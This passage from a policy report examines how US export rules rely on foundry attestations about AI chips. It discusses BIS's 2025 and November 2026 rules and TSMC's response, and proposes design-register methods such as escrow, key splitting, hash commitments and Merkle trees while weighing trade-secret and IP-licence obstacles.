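For everybody else, the rule relies on counting transistors. A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside China and the other excluded places, can attest that the advanced logic dies in the finished package contain fewer than 30 billion transistors in total. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the limit corresponds to roughly 330 square millimetres of silicon, about 40 per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 or later. The rule gives no figure for 2028, presumably by oversight.

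An approved packaging house can make the same attestation. The original list of 24 included packaging specialists such as Amkor and ASE, and several companies that run fabs, such as Samsung, Intel and TSMC. The foundry can't simply pass on a claim from any other customer.

Rebutting the presumption doesn't change a chip's legal status. Groq's first accelerator, for example, would pass the transistor test but still exceed the performance limit. The foundry would need a licence if it knew the chip's TPP, but it would no longer have to presume the chip was controlled. BIS accepted the risk that a controlled chip could pass the test because it judged that a chip below the transistor limit was very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip.

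### What the government receives

BIS gets much less information from this system than a register of designs would hold.

| Who vouches for the chip | What they attest | What BIS routinely receives |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | TPP and performance density | Company details and planned chips, if the designer applied to join the list |
| Authorised designer | TPP and performance density | Vetting form and quarterly sales, through the foundry |
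| Foundry that packages the chip | Transistor count and, from 2027, absence of HBM if the count is 30 billion or more | Nothing about the chip |
| Approved packaging house | The same as the foundry | Company details and planned work, if it applied to join the list |

The quarterly sales reports cover only authorised designers, and foundries have 30 days after the end of the quarter to file them. Nvidia is exempt because it is an approved designer, so BIS can't use these reports to count most of the world's AI chips.

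It is not quite clear which chips belong in the reports. The reporting clause covers chips in category 3A090.a and those "presumed to be" in it. A foundry might argue that it no longer has to report a chip once the designer's datasheet has rebutted the presumption. BIS's explanation of the rule suggests that officials wanted such chips reported too. They would have good reason to, because otherwise a designer that understated a chip's performance would also be keeping it out of the sales figures.

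The vetting form has 21 yes-or-no questions, none of which concerns the circuit. Some cover signs of a shell company, such as a missing website or a phone number from the wrong country. Others cover whether the customer's managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on a US government screening list, whether a freight forwarder is the final destination, and whether the customer is paying more than the market price. The foundry must explain how it resolved each "yes", and an unresolved one counts as a red flag.

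The rule does not require anyone to send BIS a layout file. A foundry or packaging house that uses the file to count transistors in a borderline case keeps it. A designer applying for approval must describe in writing the advanced chips it expects to make, including their intended uses and performance specifications. Approved companies must keep records of their applications and, if they applied to join the list, agree to visits from US officials. Those officials could ask about a design, but BIS would have no earlier copy of the layout to compare with what they were shown.

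The rule also required the least information about the customers that BIS worried about most. A mainland Chinese designer could not be approved or authorised, so the foundry had to clear its chips by transistor count. In that case, the rule did not require a vetting form, a quarterly report or a copy of the attestation. A careful foundry would surely have kept its own records, and BIS could investigate. But if another customer like Sophgo had ordered a die and TSMC had found the package to be under the limit, the reporting rules would not have required TSMC to tell BIS about the order.

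### The November 2026 rule

BIS largely closed this route for Chinese designers on 19 November 2026. Its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals mainly with data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) did not mention foundries in its press release, but the rule's summary does, and it describes amendments that "reduce the number of pathways to overcome the presumptions" for designers in places where advanced AI chips need a licence. BIS wants more oversight of companies from certain countries when they have chips made in third countries.

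A foundry now has to presume that a designer's chip is controlled if the designer is neither approved nor authorised and falls under the location test that Morrison Foerster describes. This applies even if the foundry has counted the chip's transistors and found very few.

The same rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes many US-owned buyers. BIS considers diversion unusually likely in these countries. The summary's wording suggests that designers there may also lose the transistor route. In South Korea, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) described the change as a sharp cut to the fast track through approved packaging houses, aimed at Chinese companies that set up shell companies in third countries to obtain advanced chips.

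TSMC seems to have acted on the rule immediately. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report citing two unnamed people, the company ordered affected work at 16 nanometres and below to stop unless the customer obtains a US licence. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes if the chips have no HBM and need no advanced packaging. The Financial Times reported the day before that both TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. TSMC told Reuters only that it would comply with the new regulations and did not comment on market rumours.

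Under the lost route, according to Reuters, TSMC checked the computing power and other technical characteristics of certain Chinese designs. Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. Reuters could not verify how those orders had qualified. They may have been lawful, since a small AI chip can fall below the US limits and still benefit from a 7-nanometre process.

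TSMC's staff must now check companies more closely, according to The Straits Times. The checks cover the customer's operating locations, parent companies and major shareholders, among other things, along with packaging providers and shipping routes. They also apply to orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia. TSMC therefore has to collect, for each order, the ownership information that a design declaration would contain.

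### Objections from industry and Congress

BIS wrote the 2025 rule after chip companies repeatedly asked for more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip was below the limits, and a transistor threshold is at least clear. The main complaints in January 2025 were about the companion AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, objected that the government was rushing out a major change days before a new president took office, without meaningful advice from industry. It also warned that American companies would lose markets to foreign competitors.

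The objection about consultation also applies to the foundry rules. BIS issued both of them as interim rules that took effect on publication, and invited comments afterwards. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the latest one, and Morrison Foerster advises those affected to consider commenting. The firm writes that some of the changes were unexpected and will have major effects on a wide range of industries.

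Much of the burden may fall on companies that have nothing to do with AI accelerators. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, notes that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old and that the controls threaten chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. A Chinese designer of television chips may now need a US licence for a product not meant for data centres. In South Korea, 이 reports concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry business and the country's packaging houses, which had used the fast track for customers in third countries.

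Some members of Congress have complained that the checks are too weak. When the Huawei case became public, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, called it a catastrophic failure of US export control policy. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member later demanded that the government enforce the 2025 rule, so that chipmakers "conduct adequate due diligence on their customers". This complaint is more about enforcement than the rule's text. Because the rule makes foundries responsible for the checks, its effect depends heavily on whether they expect anyone to review them.

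Other legislators have focused on chips after they leave the factory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses in May 2025, would require location checks for controlled AI chips. It might help find smuggled Nvidia processors, but it would have done nothing about the Ascend, because Huawei had no reason to add a feature that reported its chips to the US government.

### Relying on attestation

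BIS has steadily reduced the number of companies whose claims about chips it accepts, but it has not adopted a method of examining designs itself. It used to let foundries rely on customers' claims unless something looked wrong. In 2025 it limited this to customers that met its conditions and accepted transistor counts for the rest. In 2026 it stopped accepting the counts for Chinese designers, even from a foundry on its approved list.

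That approach suits a country trying to keep technology from a rival, but it would suit a treaty badly. If the United States and China both joined an agreement on AI chips, the verifier would need to accept declarations from designers in both countries. It could hardly treat every Chinese design as suspect while accepting Nvidia's datasheets unchecked. China would want Nvidia's designs examined at least as closely as its own. The evidence would have to come from the chip or its layout, so that the designer's country did not matter.

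The transistor count is evidence of this kind, so it is probably the part of the US system most useful to a register. Anyone with the layout files and the packaging plan can repeat it, but BIS did not arrange for anyone to do so. It left the count to a foundry or packaging house that earns money from the order, and it did not ask for the result. BIS does not seem to have published figures on false attestations, so it is hard to know whether this worked. Officials may have withdrawn the route for Chinese designers because they disliked what an honest count allowed, so the decision does not show that TSMC or anyone else had miscounted.

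In the Huawei case, the evidence came from TechInsights, which bought an Ascend and opened it. TechInsights sells its analyses to the chip industry, so it had commercial reasons to examine the product. By then, TSMC had made roughly 2 million dies or more. A verifier that relied on attestations would need to do such examinations routinely, and early enough to stop an order before the fab finished it.

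BIS already asks for physical tests in one setting. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, it considers applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China case by case, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States first verifies the chips' performance. But the laboratory can test only the chips that the exporter presents as AI chips. It would not have tested the chips in Sophgo's order, which went directly from the foundry to the customer.

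Honest designers also have a problem when BIS trusts only certain companies. Before November 2026, a Chinese maker of phone chips could have TSMC count the transistors and ship the order. Now neither that count nor the maker's own datasheet is enough. If BIS refuses the maker a licence, it can't ask a neutral expert body to review the layout, because none exists. Such a company might be willing to deposit its design file with a custodian if it were sure its competitors would never see it.

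## Depositing the design file or only its fingerprint

A designer can register a layout without letting the verifier read it straight away, or at all. The deposit could be the file itself, an encrypted copy whose key several parties share, a copy that stays at the foundry under seal, or only a cryptographic commitment to the file (its fingerprint). Arrangements that better protect the designer's secrets generally make it harder for the verifier to see the file if the designer stops cooperating.

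| Deposit | What goes in | Who can open it | Cost of a leak | If somebody refuses to open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full file | A readable layout, held by a custodian | The custodian, under agreed conditions | The whole design | The designer can't block it, but the custodian can |
| Encrypted file | An unreadable layout, plus pieces of the key | Any agreed number of key holders | Nothing, unless enough pieces leak too | The others go ahead if enough of them agree |
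| Sealed file | A layout in a safe at the foundry, plus a commitment | Inspectors on the foundry's premises | Little that the foundry could not already leak | The verifier has the commitment but no file |
| Commitment alone | 32 bytes | The designer | Nothing useful | The verifier can only impose a penalty |

Storage is only a minor obstacle to depositing full design files. *OASIS vs GDS* (Joseph, 2018) reports that full-chip GDSII files run to hundreds of gigabytes or even terabytes, but that the same layouts are almost 97 per cent smaller in compressed OASIS. A one-terabyte file would shrink to about 30 gigabytes. At that size, 1,300 layouts, a plausible year's worth at 16 nanometres and below, would fit on a few hard drives, at about 40 terabytes in total.

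The files that drive the mask writers are much larger than the layouts because the foundry's optical corrections add many small shapes. SemiWiki reported that one metal layer of a 45-nanometre chip grew about 900-fold from design to mask data. Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask-software company D2S, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges* that the industry can now handle 5-terabyte files and that mask shops have to archive their designs anyway. If a chip needed 60 masks averaging one terabyte each, its mask data would take up more space than the whole year's layouts. A register would therefore probably collect layouts and leave the mask data with the mask shop.

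### A full copy with a custodian

Software companies have long used this arrangement. To protect a customer that depends on its program in case it goes out of business, a vendor deposits the source code with an escrow agent, who releases it under conditions set out in a contract. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the standard terms of the escrow agent NCC give the vendor 30 days to make the deposit, and NCC then runs whatever tests the parties have agreed. A chip register would need a shorter deadline, because the foundry could make many of the masks in 30 days.

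The deposit also has to be usable. In *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend advises including everything a reasonably technical person would need to run and modify the program, such as build scripts and compilation instructions. A layout file identifies its layers only by number, so the custodian would also need the list that matches each number to a layer of the chip, and preferably the netlist. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* requires the depositor to make a new deposit after each software release and to obtain any necessary consents from third parties. For a chip, these would include the owners of licensed IP blocks.

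The parties are likely to argue most about when the custodian may open the file. Morgan Lewis (2014), another law firm, writes that release events are often the most contentious part of a software escrow negotiation and that vendors typically try to limit them to bankruptcy or closure. Overly and Karlyn's checklist in *Source Code Escrow Agreements* also includes the vendor ending support or breaching the licence. Chip designers would presumably push for narrow conditions too. A verifier would want to open a file when a sample chip doesn't match its declaration, when the foundry makes far more chips than the designer forecast, or when another government lodges a challenge.

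Opening some files at random would also be useful, because then an opening doesn't imply an accusation. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests using public random-number generators to select the missile silos that a state will show to be empty. A verifier could select layouts in the same way. If it opened 65 of 1,300 files a year (5 per cent), and ten of the 1,300 had false declarations, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of opening at least one of the ten.

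A software customer receives the code because it needs to keep the program running. The verifier needs only an answer about the chip, so its experts could examine the file on an isolated computer at the custodian's premises and leave with a written finding, which would reduce the number of copies. But a custodian holding every advanced design would still be an obvious target for spies, and one theft could expose the designers' circuits, the licensed blocks and the foundries' process rules.

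### The mask-work precedent

The US government already runs a deposit scheme for chip layouts. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects mask works, the images that make up a chip's layers, against copying. The U.S. Copyright Office began registering them in January 1985. Under the Office's *Deposit of identifying material*, the owner of a design already on sale submits four chips and a picture of every layer. The pictures can be plastic colour overlays, plots or photographs, and must be magnified at least 20 times. The chips may be defective, as long as dissecting them would still reveal the design. The deposits become government property, and the Office keeps them for as long as the protection lasts.

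The magnification rule dates from when circuits were much larger. At 20 times, a feature 50 nanometres wide becomes one micrometre wide, which is still invisible. The trade-secret exceptions are more relevant to a new register. For a chip on sale, the owner may withhold up to two of every five layers, but must replace each with either a printout of the design data on microform or a picture with the secret parts blocked out. More of the picture must be visible than hidden. For most designs that have not gone on sale, the owner may withhold any layer and remove the secrets from the printout.

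A chip at tape-out has not gone on sale, so the looser exception is the closer parallel. That exception would be far too lenient for a register of AI chips, because a designer could withhold the gate and active-silicon layers and so prevent software from counting the transistors. The copyright rules can allow this because the owner wants the registration and needs to deposit only enough to identify its work. A designer trying to disguise an accelerator would want to keep the register from identifying the chip.

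### Splitting the key

The custodian is a less attractive target if it can't read what it holds. The designer can encrypt the layout with a 256-bit key and split the key among several parties using Shamir's secret sharing, a 1979 method that lets any group of a chosen size recover it.

Suppose the key is the number 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The designer picks a random slope, say 17, and draws the line

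y = 42 + 17x

The holders receive the points at x = 1, 2 and 3, where y is 59, 76 and 93. The first and third holders can work out that the slope is (93 − 59) / 2 = 17 and that the line starts at 59 − 17 = 42. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can start anywhere. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime so that even the size of a share reveals nothing. Requiring three holders takes a parabola instead of a line, and each additional holder required raises the degree of the polynomial by one.

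If there are n holders and any k of them can open the file, then any n − k + 1 can block it. Suppose the United States, China and three neutral bodies each hold one share. With k = 3, the neutral bodies could open any file over the objections of both governments. With k = 4, they would need the agreement of at least one government, but either government could block an opening with the help of one neutral body. Choosing k is a political decision that depends on whether the parties fear collusion or obstruction more.

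Encryption also makes the deposit harder to check. A custodian can't run tests on an encrypted file, so a designer could deposit random data and hope that nobody ever assembled the key. Opening some deposits at random would deter this. Alternatively, a computer that both sides had inspected could check the layout, encrypt it, split the key and then erase its memory.

### A sealed file at the foundry

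The foundry already holds the layout, so keeping a copy in a safe on its premises adds little risk for the designer. The International Atomic Energy Agency's model safeguards agreement allows a similar arrangement. A state can ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises instead of sending it to them, as long as it keeps the information available for further examination.

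For a chip, the verifier would put its own seal on the safe and keep a commitment to the file, so it could detect a substitution even if someone defeated the seal. A file sealed at the foundry can also be more complete than the designer's copy, because it can include the licensed blocks that only the foundry inserts.

The weakness is that the host government can keep inspectors out. Nvidia's layouts would mostly be in Taiwan, and those for a Chinese accelerator made by a Chinese foundry would be in China. In a serious dispute, the verifier might be unable to reach the file it most needed. A second copy stored abroad, encrypted with a split key, would reduce this risk, and designers would probably accept it more readily than a readable copy.

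### What a commitment can do by itself

A commitment relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits whether the input is a sentence or a terabyte of polygons. For a hash n bits long, an attacker using brute force would need about 2ⁿ attempts to find a file that produces a given hash, and about 2^(n/2) to find any two files with the same hash. Finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash by brute force would therefore take about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

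*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a scheme of this kind for North Korea's nuclear programme. The United States wants a complete list of sites before it makes concessions, but North Korea doesn't want to hand over a list that could be used to choose targets. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the full list at the start and reveal sites one by one as the talks progressed.

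A hash conceals its input only if nobody can guess that input. Nobody could feasibly guess a layout, but an outsider could hash every plausible combination of foundry, process and die size until one matched. The designer therefore adds a long random number before hashing and keeps it secret until the commitment is opened. Philippe and colleagues add a second random number, supplied by the inspectors, which proves that the other side made the commitment after receiving that number.

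The scheme must also prevent the designer from registering several versions and later revealing whichever is most convenient. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026), a paper on hidden ownership marks in layouts, has the owner file a commitment with an independent time-stamping service before releasing the design, and only the earliest valid record for each design counts.

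A fingerprint doesn't help a verifier who needs to see the design file and can't get it. The designer might refuse, go bankrupt or report that a hard drive had failed, and the verifier couldn't tell whether the file was lost or hidden. An agreement would need a penalty that applied whatever the excuse, such as holding the design's remaining wafers at the fab. That threat would be strong early in production but weak once most of the chips had shipped. A fingerprint alone is therefore probably not enough for powerful chips.

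### Hashing a chip layer by layer

With a single hash of the whole layout, the designer has to reveal everything or nothing. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the parts separately and then hashing the hashes together in pairs. For a toy chip with four layers, where r₁ to r₄ are secret random numbers:

A = hash(active silicon, r₁)

G = hash(gates, r₂)

M = hash(first metal, r₃)

N = hash(second metal, r₄)

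T = hash(A, G)

W = hash(M, N)

Root = hash(T, W)

The designer registers only the root. If the verifier later asks for the first metal layer, the designer supplies it along with r₃, N and T. The verifier computes M from the layer and r₃, W from M and N, and the root from T and W. If the result matches the registered root, the layer is the one the designer committed to. The verifier can check this without seeing the transistors. Doubling the number of parts adds only one hash to the proof.

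Philippe and colleagues also use a tree to test whether a declaration is complete. They lay a grid of 151,200 points over North Korea and give every point an entry in the tree, even where there is no site. If the United States suspects a location, North Korea can open the entry for that point and show whether it declared anything there. A foundry could do the same for masks by giving every possible serial number an entry. An inspector could then read a plate's number and ask the foundry to open the matching entry, and an empty entry would show that the plate was undeclared.

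A register might have to last for decades, and a hash function can become insecure in that time. Cryptographers expected for years that someone would find two files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, and researchers eventually produced two such PDFs. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions so that the commitment stays secure if at least one of them does. This would also let each government nominate a function it trusts.

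### Why the same layout can have different hashes

Foundries already use simple fingerprints to check that a file has arrived intact. *From design to tape-out in SCL 180nm CMOS integrated circuit fabrication technology* (2019), a guide to an Indian manufacturing process, has designers compute a checksum for this purpose. Such checksums detect accidental corruption but don't prevent fraud, because it is easy to construct two different files with the same checksum. A cryptographic hash makes this much harder, but a register has to compare files that different companies have opened and saved with different software, which can change the hash even when the design is the same.

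Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault (2018), in *Layout Database File Control*, explain how easily the hash of a layout changes. Opening a GDSII file and saving it again is enough, because the file contains its creation date. The order of the cells, the reusable pieces from which a layout is built, is arbitrary. A wire can be a line with a width or a polygon. A polygon is a list of corners that can start anywhere and go in either direction, so these two lists describe the same rectangle:

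(0,0) (0,4) (10,4) (10,0)

(10,4) (10,0) (0,0) (0,4)

There are eight ways to write a rectangle, since its outline can start at any of four corners and run in either direction, and more if it is split into smaller rectangles. Newer formats add more choices. *Is it time to switch to OASIS.MASK?* notes that OASIS has 26 types of trapezoid and 11 ways to describe repetition. A recent extension called MULTIGON stores true curves.

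The solution is to convert every layout to a canonical form, which permits only one description of each shape, before hashing it. The open-source program *klayout-geom 0.0.1*, from klayout-rs, merges shapes that touch or overlap, starts each polygon at its lowest corner and lists the corners clockwise. A patent by Chapman and Grebinski (2012), *Methods and devices for independent evaluation of cell integrity, changes and origin*, covers a way to do this for the parts of a design and compare the hashes with those of other files and libraries.

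Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault propose a geometric signature, which contains a separate hash for each layer and each rectangular window of the chip. Two companies can compare signatures to see which layers differ and roughly where. This would suit designs with licensed blocks that the foundry inserts, because the designer's signature and the foundry's should differ only in the windows that contain those blocks.

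They write that the signature contains no sensitive information and that a company can safely send it to any partner. That seems too optimistic for a public register. Windows with identical contents have identical hashes, so a competitor could count the processing blocks if they happened to line up with the windows. Anyone who had licensed the same IP block could also test whether the design contained it. The designer can prevent both by adding a different random number to each window and putting the results in a Merkle tree. An Nvidia H100 die has about 81,400 windows of 0.1 by 0.1 millimetres. With 64 layers, the tree has 5.2 million entries, and the proof for any one of them needs 23 other hashes, or 736 bytes.

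A canonical form works only if everyone agrees on the geometry. Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault found that layout programs differ in how they fill a corner when a line has a segment shorter than its width, so a register should probably accept only polygons. Curved shapes in mask data are harder to handle. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of mask error correction quality for low-k1 curvilinear mask lithography*, cut the mask file for a large test layout from about 4.0 to 1.8 gigabytes by using fewer points to draw the curves. The two masks should be nearly the same, but most of their hashes would differ. To compare such files, the verifier needs both files and software that tolerates small deviations.

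Geometric comparisons also commonly ignore text labels and how the file is organised, as Tech Design Forum's *Six reasons why you need better cross-platform validation of OASIS layout database* notes. Labels have no effect on the silicon, but they can help a reviewer work out what a block does. The designer should therefore register an ordinary hash of the original file with the geometric signature.

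### A commitment to finished chips

In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Naci Cankaya proposes a commitment to the identifiers of individual chips rather than to their designs. Chip makers typically burn an identifier into each die while testing the wafer. It usually encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it, and an inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Cankaya assumes that TSMC keeps a record of these identifiers, and asks the company to put them in a Merkle tree and publish the new root each time it adds a batch. The identifiers and batch sizes would stay secret, although TSMC could show them to cleared inspectors later.

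The commitment is meant to protect the record from tampering. In December 2025, US authorities shut down a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. A few months earlier, Taiwan had detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing secrets of the company's 2-nanometre process. Cankaya worries that an insider might also delete records of smuggled chips from the production database. Once the root is public, TSMC can't alter the record undetected. The commitment would cost almost nothing, and it would be more credible if TSMC made it before any dispute began.

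If TSMC later opened the record, a verifier could confirm that it had not changed since the date of the root, count the chips and look up any of them. A TSMC chip from the same period that was missing from the record would be evidence of secret production. But the root alone doesn't show how many chips there are, and it can't prove that the record was complete when TSMC committed to it. Cankaya considers a false record far-fetched, because somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and then keep potential whistleblowers quiet. That argument is fair for chips that TSMC has already made, but weaker for chips made under a treaty, when a government would have a reason to hide some.

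The record also wouldn't show what a chip does or who has it. The TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend 910B would probably appear in it like any others, since TSMC made them for a paying customer.

TSMC could connect its record to a design register by adding the design's registration number to each entry. An inspector who read the identifier of a chip in a data centre could ask TSMC to open that chip's entry, and then find the registered layout. Each entry would need its own random number, because the identifiers are easy to guess. A lot usually has 25 wafers, so with 60 large dies on each, it has only 1,500 possible identifiers. The inspector would still rely on TSMC to have entered the right design for each wafer.

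## Reconciling inspection with design secrets, licensed IP and foundry contracts

A complete layout file contains trade secrets belonging to the designer, the companies that licensed IP blocks to it, and the foundry. Confidentiality agreements among these companies restrict who may see the file. Even if Nvidia agreed to register a design, the verifier would need permission from Nvidia's IP vendors and from TSMC, or a law that made their permission unnecessary.

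| Owner | What the file would reveal | What forbids disclosure now |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Architecture, built-in code, products not yet on sale | The foundry's agreement with its customer, and trade-secret law |
| IP vendor | The full layout of a block that many customers license | The licence, and the vendor's own agreement with the foundry |
| Foundry | Many of its process rules, and the cells it supplies | The agreement that designers sign to get the process design kit, and in Taiwan a national-security law |

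### What each owner could lose

A large chip usually goes on sale a year or so after tape-out, so the register would always hold details of many unannounced products. A rival that obtained these details could find out how many arithmetic blocks the next accelerator has and how much memory each one can reach. It could also extract any program stored in the chip's read-only memory, because the bits are visible in the layout. Designers often finish this code late and may deliver it only days before tape-out, according to Synopsys' *Guidelines for Successful IP Integration and Tapeout*, so a verifier that collected the layout a few weeks early would have the wrong file. The declaration is worth protecting too, because an official who knew how many chips Nvidia planned to make could profit by trading its shares.

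Some of these secrets lose value when the chip launches, because anyone can then buy it and US law allows people to copy its layers for analysis, as the company TechInsights does commercially. But imaging dozens of layers of a 5-nanometre chip is slow and expensive, and the images contain errors that the design file does not.

An IP vendor sells the same block to many customers, so one leak could hurt its business with all of them. Design & Reuse, a website that lists IP blocks for sale, describes a chip built from 32 libraries, with 303 blocks from five vendors. A verifier would need all five vendors' consent to see the whole layout. The designer also has secrets to protect from its vendors. *BlindMarket* (2026), which proposes a way for customers to check a block before buying it, notes that such dealings can expose the customer's sensitive data as well as the vendor's design.

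Software can infer many of the foundry's confidential rules from a layout. For example, it can measure every gap between neighbouring wires on a layer. If millions of gaps are exactly 20 nanometres wide and none is narrower, the minimum allowed is almost certainly 20 nanometres. Other rules apply only in certain situations, such as beside a very wide wire, and inferring them takes more examples. *Layout Verification Using Open-Source Software* (Krinke, 2024) counts 1,142 rules for one 180-nanometre process, and advanced processes have many more. A single layout wouldn't reveal all of them, but a store of several hundred layouts for the same process might reveal nearly all.

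A rival with these rules would know what TSMC can print but not how to print it, since a layout contains no etching recipes or machine settings. The mask data would reveal more, because its optical corrections reflect the foundry's model of its lithography. This is another reason to leave that data with the mask shop.

Foundries protect their design rules by contract. Muse, a company that helps start-ups get access to TSMC's processes, requires a three-way non-disclosure agreement with TSMC and the customer before it shares TSMC's design kits. Taiwan's National Security Act adds criminal penalties for passing trade secrets abroad if they involve designated core technologies, which include chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below. Prosecutors used this law in the 2025 case over TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets. Old processes are less sensitive, and anyone can download design kits for SkyWater's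 130-nanometre process and one of GlobalFoundries' 180-nanometre processes.

Prototypes may involve still more owners, because several customers share the cost of one set of masks on a multi-project wafer. In comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) describes typical batches of a few hundred dies for each design. An inspector who examined these masks to check one customer's design would also see the others. The verifier should therefore give each design its own entry and compare it only with that design's part of the masks.

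### Who holds the complete file

When IP vendors give their layouts only to the foundry, the designer never receives the complete layout of its own chip. *System and method for performing intellectual property merge* (Tsai and Hsieh, 2006), a TSMC patent, describes how the foundry's engineers insert the missing blocks, check the result against the process rules and the designer's netlist, and report any errors to the designer. Some designers prefer to do this themselves in a "customer room" at the foundry, which can take several days.

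Tsai and Hsieh propose an online system in which the designer uploads its files and selects each licensed block by name and version. A server merges the layouts, runs the checks and returns a report, while a firewall stops the vendors' layouts from reaching the designer. The designer then uses the report to decide whether to accept the finished file, having seen only part of the layout.

However, CERN's *Integration of non-OA IP blocks into a Digital-on-Top design flow* (2026), a guide for chip designers at the physics laboratory, describes foundry memory blocks that arrive with GDSII layouts. A designer using only such blocks can have the complete file.

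The foundry must have the complete file to make the masks, so it should deposit the merged layout, or a fingerprint of it if the rules allow. The designer would still sign the declaration and register the file it sent, since only the designer can vouch for its own circuits and their purpose. An IP vendor could register each version of a block once, and the entries for individual chips would refer to it. Software could then remove the registered blocks from the merged layout and check whether the rest matches the designer's file. Any large circuit found in neither the registered blocks nor the designer's file would need an explanation.

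This division of the job also makes it clearer who is responsible for a discrepancy. If a merged block contains thousands of undeclared multipliers, the designer may not know about them, but the vendor or the foundry should. Exempting licensed blocks would be simpler, but a designer could then keep its arithmetic units out of the register by ordering them from a sister company as "licensed IP".

Packaging houses would need information from the foundry too. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that a packaging house can't accurately attest to a finished chip before receiving it, or without technical details from the foundry. Contracts would have to let the foundry share at least the die's area, process and transistor count.

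### Tags for licensed blocks

Foundries already scan customers' layouts and report some of what they find to other companies. IP vendors often earn a royalty on each chip or wafer, so they need to know which designs contain their blocks. EE Times (2000) reported that an industry group, the Virtual Socket Interface Alliance (VSIA), had adopted a tagging method from the library vendor Artisan Components as a standard. An IP vendor adds a short text record to its block, and free software can list all the tagged blocks in a layout.

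TSMC (2001) announced that it was the first chipmaker to use the system. The tags sit in a previously unused layer of the GDSII file, and TSMC reads them while preparing the masks. It uses them to produce royalty reports and to warn customers about outdated versions of a block. With the customer's approval, it can also report how many working chips a block yields.

The tags later became more detailed. VSIA (2006) required fields such as the block's owner, technology, version and date. The IP Tagging Working Group's *Download Soft IP Tagging* covers a standard for soft IP, whose tags must survive synthesis and layout so that they appear in the final GDSII file. Intel requires its suppliers and its own IP teams to follow a tagging specification based on the industry standard.

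A foundry could run the same scan and send a verifier the list of licensed blocks, without anyone outside the foundry examining the polygons. Several HBM interfaces on the list would be strong evidence that the chip was an accelerator. IP vendors would probably object less to this than to depositing their layouts, since they want foundries to count their blocks anyway.

But a tag is only text, so a designer can delete it, or copy one from a harmless block, without changing the silicon. Tags also cover only the blocks that somebody chose to tag, and an accelerator's designer may have drawn the multipliers itself. A geometric fingerprint of each licensed block would be harder to fake, and the foundry could compare it with the matching part of the merged layout.

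### Making disclosure lawful

Confidentiality agreements usually allow a company to make disclosures that the law requires, often after warning the other party so that it can ask a court for protection. If the law required registration, companies could therefore register designs covered by many existing contracts without renegotiating them. Under a voluntary register, Nvidia could submit its own circuits, but TSMC would still have no right to hand over the licensed blocks.

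A treaty alone may not be enough either, because treaties mainly bind governments. Each government would need to write the treaty's duties into national law, as Australia did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of industry. The Australian act (Australian Government, 1994) covers facility agreements and managed access, which limits what inspectors see. It also makes it an offence to interfere with monitoring equipment or make false or misleading statements.

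New IP licences could include a clause that lets the foundry deposit the merged layout and the verifier examine it under stated conditions. Foundries are well placed to insist on this because, as Bloom and colleagues observe, they broker IP blocks as well as making chips. TSMC, for example, could require the clause from every vendor in its catalogue. Old licences would remain a problem for years, and a vendor with an essential block could refuse, so consent clauses would probably work best as a supplement to legislation.

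National law should also protect employees who report cheating. Scher and Thiergart suggest whistleblower programmes to detect secret chip supply chains. US trade-secret law already protects people who report a suspected violation in confidence to a federal, state or local official. It doesn't list international inspectors, so a registration law would need to add them.

Designers would also want legal protection for whatever they submit, and the U.S. Code's provisions on chemical inspections offer a detailed model. They protect trade secrets and commercial information, including plant designs, operating methods and sales. A chip law would presumably list layouts, licensed blocks and planned volumes. The chemical provisions also exempt protected information from freedom-of-information requests. If officials want to publish some of it in the national interest, they must normally give the company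 30 days' notice and hear its objections. An official who deliberately leaks it can go to prison for up to five years, and the same provisions apply to the international inspectors.

One exception lets officials share the information with other federal agencies to enforce any law, not just the one on chemical weapons. If a chip register had the same exception, designers might worry that antitrust or tax investigators would read their declarations. They would answer more candidly if the law creating the register allowed the declarations to be used only for verification.

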